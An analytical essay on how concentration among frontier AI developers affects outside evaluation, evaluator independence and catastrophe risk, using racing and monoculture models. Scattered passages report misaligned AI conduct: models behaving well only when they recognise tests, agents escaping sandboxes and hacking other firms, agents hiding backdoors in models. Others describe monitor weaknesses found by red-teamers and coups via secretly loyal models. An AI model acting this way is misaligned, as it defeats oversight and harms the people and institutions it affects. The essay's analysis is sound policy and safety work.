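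On September 11, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepted that AI could now solve major open problems but objected to companies' race to do so. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, they argue that mathematics also aims to advance "conceptual understanding and insight", and that mass-producing proofs endangers the human community that does this. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

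Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medalists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agreed that understanding is what matters, but pointed out that mathematicians already rely on computer-assisted proofs and on arguments too long for any one person to absorb. A community could learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This argument doesn't depend on Nguyen working for a frontier developer, but it requires enough mathematicians to have the time and funding to interpret proofs they did not discover.

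Two months later Buckmaster had results of his own that went further. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions and involved heavy use of AI.

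So a university professor with one or two collaborators could still compete with OpenAI on the problem OpenAI had chosen. But Buckmaster needed AI companies' models, and one of his collaborators worked for such a company. Tao's post also reports that Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem. Mathematicians without a colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI have to wait for such models to become public.

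### What outsiders can do with open models and cheap access

Researchers outside the large firms can now do many things that were impossible a few years ago. The mathematician Matthew Baker worries about AI's effect on the profession but calls it "a fantastic tool". His *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) describes using it to prove and formalize new theorems and to write software. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published five months before the Navier–Stokes dispute, Tao looked forward to studying thousands of problems at once instead of one at a time.

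A small team can also use AI without a frontier model. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar released a candidate solution to the Euler problem without an outside force. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (Anima on AI, 2026) explains that they found it with a specialized neural network that builds in the laws of physics. Tao (2026) considered the candidate promising but said a rigorous proof of its stability was still missing and might take enormous computational and theoretical effort. OpenAI's agents had just settled the same question in about two days. Even so, the team's approach was productive, since Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for Navier–Stokes also began with an approximate solution found by computer and then showed that an exact one existed nearby.

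Outsiders have made important discoveries about AI itself. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), a team from nonprofits and universities, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using a service that OpenAI sold to customers. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The team found similar effects in open-weight models, so other researchers could look for the cause inside the model. OpenAI and others did follow-up studies.

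Some outside research has changed how companies build their models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, introduced a simpler way to train models on human preferences, and Meta later used it for Llama 3. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Because Ai2 publishes those data, other researchers can find out which choices mattered.

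These examples are good evidence that a shortage of compute doesn't prevent important research. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can keep checking frontier models, because most of the work was on models that were cheap to train or already on sale. Betley and colleagues also depended on OpenAI to offer its training service and let them use it for this purpose.

Researchers often can't be sure how far findings from an open-weight model apply to a frontier model. A method for detecting deception may well work on both, but the frontier model may have abilities that the open one lacks, or its developer may have trained it differently in ways that matter. If OpenAI's next model learned to hide a dangerous ability, researchers could use an open-weight model to study how such hiding works and how to detect it, but they would need OpenAI to give them access to the new model to find out whether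 it was hiding anything.

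## How independent are the people who check frontier developers?

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Outside evaluators are separate organizations that test a developer's models or safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR and a few similar groups now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can see far more than a university team with a paid account. In return, they accept conditions on what they study and publish.

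An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it would lose something by displeasing the company it evaluates. Interference is more serious, and occurs when the company uses its power over the evaluator, for example by removing an unwelcome finding or punishing the person who reported it. Nearly everyone who checks frontier developers has some conflict of interest. There are far fewer documented cases of interference, though outsiders would not hear about a finding that nobody was allowed to publish.

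### How a checker can depend on the company

Pay is the most obvious tie between developers and the people who check them, and the best evidence about it comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and double-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pay.

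METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Even a well-funded evaluator needs access to models, which developers can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Only about five American developers are at the frontier, so losing access to one would leave a large gap in an evaluator's work. This makes offending a developer riskier than it would be if fifty companies built frontier models.

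The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and other private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

Finally, an evaluator's staff may hope for a job at the company they are checking, which could pay them far more. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally prevent people from going straight from checking a company to working for it. Public research funders face the same problem. Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research agency ARIA, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA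 governance* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", but did not allege that Clifford had misused the position.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing AI models for deceptive behavior, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough. It points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

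In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR in October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes their internal workings).

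The terms at Anthropic come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The terms at OpenAI come from OpenAI's announcement, Mowshowitz, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

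| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, on a continuing basis | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models and records. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides |
| Choice of questions | METR carries out its own risk assessments | An agreed subject for each evaluator. METR sets its own priorities within one large training run |
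| Pay | Anthropic's principle is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports. Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information or delay publication |

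METR has much broader access at Anthropic than the other evaluators have at OpenAI. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. They could still be a first step, since OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

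The restriction on internal models is particularly important because a model can be dangerous before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. That danger is the main reason to let evaluators in. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it would give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could tell the public only about released models.

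Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both Apollo and Transluce may explain how such restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI turned down. These disclosures make it harder for OpenAI to interfere unnoticed. If Transluce objects to a restriction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but the agreement gives it no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

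Goodfire, by contrast, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could be very useful to OpenAI without telling the public much about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. One is the consulting firm Accenture, which also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. But Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a subsidiary of an Anthropic investor could evaluate Anthropic.

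### What METR has been able to publish

METR has criticized Anthropic without losing its access. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and revealed little about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR broader access.

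METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain, which nobody could have known from the public version alone. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

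METR then published a longer study of Anthropic's research on November 5, after eleven weeks of work. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. The public version leaves out information that Anthropic considered commercially sensitive.

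Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on AI research and development at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that could read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

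Because of these redactions, readers can't check METR's evidence and have to trust its judgment. The redactions are not a clear sign of interference, since Anthropic let METR publish a worrying conclusion and broadly agrees with it, and the missing details could help competitors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but they are weaker evidence about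 whether it has chosen not to look for some problems. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

### When a developer buys the testing tools

OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a start-up that makes software for testing AI applications. A bank, for example, can use the software to test a customer service chatbot by sending it thousands of hostile messages, such as attempts to extract another customer's details, and recording which ones succeed. The bank can run the same tests with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see which is safest. Promptfoo's customers included more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies.

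OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. Promptfoo promised to keep its main tool open source and continue supporting existing customers. People who test Claude or Gemini can therefore keep using the tool, and its license allows them to fork it if OpenAI neglects their needs. But OpenAI now employs the people who decide which new attacks to include and which competitors' models to support first. This is a conflict of interest, though there is no public evidence so far that they have favored OpenAI's models. Customers of the paid service may also hesitate to let OpenAI's staff see where their systems are weak.

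An evaluator whose investors hope to sell to a developer one day has a similar reason not to embarrass that developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

### Money for academics and critics

Many university researchers have taken money from the industry, though they may seem more independent than evaluators who work in a developer's offices. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compare this funding to the tobacco industry's support for scientists, which helped that industry look responsible and find sympathetic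 experts.

Research on tobacco shows why independence might matter. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies had good reason to look for scientists who already doubted the danger, so the money may not have changed these authors' minds. But by helping those scientists do more work, the companies could still change the balance of published opinion.

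Nobody has shown an effect of this size in AI research. The Abdallas measured how many professors had received industry money but did not test whether those professors reached different conclusions. Many grants go to technical work with no obvious bearing on a company's reputation, and a professor with a Google grant may still feel free to criticize OpenAI.

A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, offers stronger evidence of pressure. The think tank had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who led a New America team that studied monopolies, praised a European fine against Google. The *New York Times* reported that Schmidt complained to New America's president, and that the think tank soon parted with the whole team. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct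 toward colleagues.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who take no money from a developer and sign no agreement with it still have to follow its terms of service. Those terms usually forbid attempts to make a model produce dangerous or illegal content, which many safety tests involve. The developer can close the account of a researcher who breaks these terms, and might sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue them if they follow rules on privacy and on how to report what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

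The second promise is harder to keep, because a safety researcher and a criminal may send a model the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside organizations, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance. Developers could also give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Either change would end a company's sole control over who may test its models.

In at least one well-documented case, a company punished a tester. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from famous films. Midjourney banned him, and when he opened another account to continue testing, it banned that too. His tests concerned copyright, but a company could also ban someone for testing whether a model helps with weapons.

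No frontier developer appears to have fully adopted both of the protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed. OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard legal promise for AI research that other companies can adopt. Developers more often pay people they invite to look for flaws, but this lets them choose the testers and often the questions.

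### Whether safety researchers should work inside

A developer's own safety staff know more about its models than any outside evaluator does, but the developer pays them and can fire them. Several have recently decided that they could not do enough from within. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued more generally for leaving in an essay titled *If you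 prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

People who leave a frontier developer can speak more freely and advise governments or outside evaluators. They also stop lending their reputations to the company. If enough of them left, the company might have to slow down, since it would have fewer people who could make its models safe enough to sell.

Staff who stay at a frontier developer can fix problems before anyone outside knows about them. They can influence how a model is trained, whereas an evaluator usually comments on what the company has already done. If a cautious researcher leaves, the company might also hire a less cautious one and release its next model on the same day it would have anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed despite estimating the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%. Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

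Much of the disagreement is about whether safety staff can change a decision that would cost the company money. If they can, one researcher in the right job may prevent more harm than a dozen outside critics. Otherwise, safety staff mainly make the company's products more reliable and its promises more believable. Public evidence is poor because companies rarely announce which launches their safety staff delayed, while people who resign often explain what went wrong.

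Companies can also use financial pressure to discourage former employees from criticizing them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the agreements are still a documented case of a company interfering with potential critics.

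A dispute in October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

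OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company publicly defended the decision after what it called "a thorough investigation". OpenAI has not published the details or linked the firings to METR. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI interfered with an outside check by removing the person responsible for helping with it, but if OpenAI's is right, it enforced ordinary rules that any company with dangerous secrets would need. Either way, current employees may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, and the three say that some are already afraid to speak up.

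The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI did not end it. On October 22 METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month.

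## Does concentration make an AI catastrophe more or less likely?

Nobody can measure how concentration affects the risk of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. The debate therefore relies on mathematical models, comparisons with other fields and a few recent incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the latest international review of AI risks, focuses on dangers that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no chapter on concentration in the industry. The debate covers several dangers, and concentration may reduce one while increasing another. People could lose control of an AI system, someone could use one to kill many people, or a small group could use one to seize power.

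### When everyone has the same blind spot

In a monoculture, many people rely on the same system or method, so a fault in it affects all of them at once. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

Suppose a company runs five safety checks on an AI model, and each check misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. All five miss it only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time if they fail independently, but 30% of the time if they always fail together, in which case four of the checks add nothing. Even if only 10% of flaws are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least 10% will get through, however many similar checks the company adds.

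AI models may already have a flaw of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass five tests as easily as one. Researchers might still catch it by examining its internal workings or monitoring it after release. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that developers increasingly combine safeguards from different stages in this way. It also reports that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

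*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, in a model of hiring, that a shared system can also do harm when nothing unusual goes wrong. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, they get identical rankings.

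In an example with invented numbers, two firms choose among three applicants worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiters rank the applicants correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order 30%. The algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Competitor uses its own recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
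|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it and average 5.00, less than the 5.13 they would have averaged if neither had. With separate recruiters, the firm that chooses second sometimes hires the best applicant after the first has wrongly passed them over. When the shared algorithm gets the order wrong, both firms pass over the best applicant.

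Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm with this effect always exists under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm does better when its competitor ranks applicants less accurately.

The loss in this example is under 3%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem also depends on two firms wanting the same applicant, and AI developers looking for flaws are not in that position. The finding that applies to AI safety is that a slightly less accurate second opinion can be worth more than a repeat of the first.

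Concentration and monoculture don't always go together. A single company could run five very different checks, so concentration need not produce monoculture. Monoculture can also arise without concentration, for example if fifty companies all use the same testing software. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure environments in July 2026 and hacked into other companies. Competition did not prevent these similar failures, although their causes may have been different. Adding more frontier developers would not necessarily add much variety, because most of them build similar kinds of model.

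### Errors that few outsiders are in a position to find

A company's own staff may miss a flaw because they all share an assumption, or because finding it would delay a launch. Outsiders can make up for this, but only if there are enough of them and they can see the relevant evidence. If each of twenty outside teams independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 64%, compared with 23% for five teams. If nobody notices it, the company releases the model, or uses it internally, with the flaw still in place.

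This calculation assumes that the teams search for flaws in different ways and have access to the model. Twenty teams running the same test would do little better than one, and teams with ordinary paid accounts cannot find a flaw in a model that the developer uses only internally. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the work by Bengio and colleagues, mentions that companies' economic incentives discourage transparency.

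The danger comes from having few outside experts with access, which is different from having few developers. Having fewer developers could even make outside checking easier. If sixty people in the world were qualified to evaluate frontier models, there would be twelve for each of five companies but only about one for each of fifty.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and both can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

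Advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally.
- Somebody at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. If the army and government later adopted the model, the hidden loyalty would spread with it.
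- The leaders of a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons faster than anyone could respond.

Concentration makes it easier to seize power using AI. A plotter would have fewer companies to take over, a company with a big lead would have no equal to expose or oppose it, and a hidden loyalty built into one popular model would reach more institutions. If there were several developers of similar strength, a government could use one company's AI to inspect another's.

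Better control over AI does not stop a small group from using it to seize power, and could make that easier. A model that always obeys its developer is less likely to act on its own goals, but it is also what such a group needs. The two dangers can combine. A group that used AI to overpower everyone else would have to trust it with enormous authority, and would have few people left to help restrain it if it turned out to have goals of its own.

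This forecast is based on history, and nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. Today's models could not run an army, and a plotter would still face courts, rival states and millions of people who could refuse to cooperate. However, some of what a plotter would need exists. The leading developers have more capable models than the ones they release. It can also be cheap to give a model a backdoor, a behavior that it shows only after a secret trigger. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) links to a report that Claude agents had hidden backdoors in AI models for under $30. A lasting loyalty to one person would be much harder to train and conceal, because it would have to guide a model's decisions in situations its creator never foresaw.

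### Whether fewer competitors would race less

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model in favor of fewer developers. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

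Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now consider a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

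*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team racing against many others probably won't win, so it has less reason to worry that its own AI will cause the disaster, but it gains just as much from each precaution it skips.

The result changes when teams know more. The next table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived, with enmity set at 0.5.

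| What each team knows | Skill matters little (*µ* = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (*µ* = 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Nobody knows the real values of *µ* and *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts.

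Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain. Their case for merging relies on a model with the strong assumption that only the winning team's AI affects the outcome, so a careless team that finishes second does no harm. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by slowing down, so it never makes an honest mistake that an outsider could have caught. And it counts an AI that works as its developer intended as a success, even if the developer uses it to seize power. The model gives a reason to expect less racing among fewer teams, but it cannot show that concentration is safer overall because it leaves out shared blind spots, undetected errors and abuse of power.

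### Whether fewer companies could agree on limits

A developer that wants to slow down may do so only if its competitors do too, because otherwise they could overtake it. Five companies make ten pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty make 1,225. Each company's promises also need checking, which is easier with five.

Some recent evidence suggests that a small group of companies can at least reach an agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The group was small enough for the companies' leaders to sit around one table at the White House.

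But the agreement may have been easy to reach because it requires little of the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine lists independent audits among the commitments, whereas Linford says the accord has no outside audit requirement and no penalties. Both could be right if the companies promised audits that nobody can force them to carry out. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force. None of the six companies was Chinese, although the United States and China have separately taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

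A small group can also agree on rules that mainly benefit its own members, such as requirements that a large company can easily afford but a new one cannot. Even a sincere agreement to slow down may look like a cartel. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Whether dangerous capabilities would spread less

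If every developer of powerful AI has some chance of releasing a dangerous model or letting criminals steal it, the total risk grows with the number of developers. With an invented risk of 2% each, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for five developers and 64% for fifty. Unlike the racing model, this calculation does not assume that only the winner's AI matters.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. The government could make these requests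 because one company still controlled each model.

It could not have done the same with an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards quite easily, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed.

However, Epoch AI estimates that keeping the best models closed currently delays the spread of their capabilities by only about four months. Even that could be valuable if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. But restricting a model to a few trusted partners gives them an advantage over everyone else and means fewer outsiders can look for problems with it. Open models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it used one to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

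### A few companies still race

Frontier AI companies are still racing at the current level of concentration, despite the hope that fewer competitors would race less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs one of these companies, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also writes, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

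The racing model helps explain why having few companies is not enough to make the race safe. Today's companies can test each other's released models, so the version of the model with public capabilities probably fits them best. In that version, the leader's level of safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team and *e* is the enmity between teams. A leader with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of only 0.2, whether it had one competitor or nine. More competitors increase the danger because they make a close second place more likely. Two evenly matched companies could therefore be more dangerous than ten with a clear leader.

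The last few mergers would also reduce the danger most. In the simplest version, with *µ* and *e* equal to 1, going from six teams to five reduces it only from 83% to 80%, while going from five to two reduces it to 50%. A single team would have nobody to race, but it would also have the best opportunity to seize power.

The recent acquisitions and license-and-hire deals therefore do little to reduce racing, even if the model is right. Groq and Hugging Face were not training frontier models. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left the race, but none of them was close to winning, and their staff went to companies that were still competing.

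Competition may also encourage safety. Amodei says that when researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It requires companies to compete for researchers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

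Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. OpenAI published limits of its own on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Linford notes that they gave government no role. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that may be only a few months. The delay shows that a company in a close race can choose to slow down, but not that it would do so for long if its competitors kept going.

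### Whether outsiders catch what insiders miss

Some people reasonably argue that large developers can manage the risks themselves. A developer's staff see much more of its models than outsiders do and have far more compute. If the staff find nearly everything that matters, losing some outside experts would do little harm.

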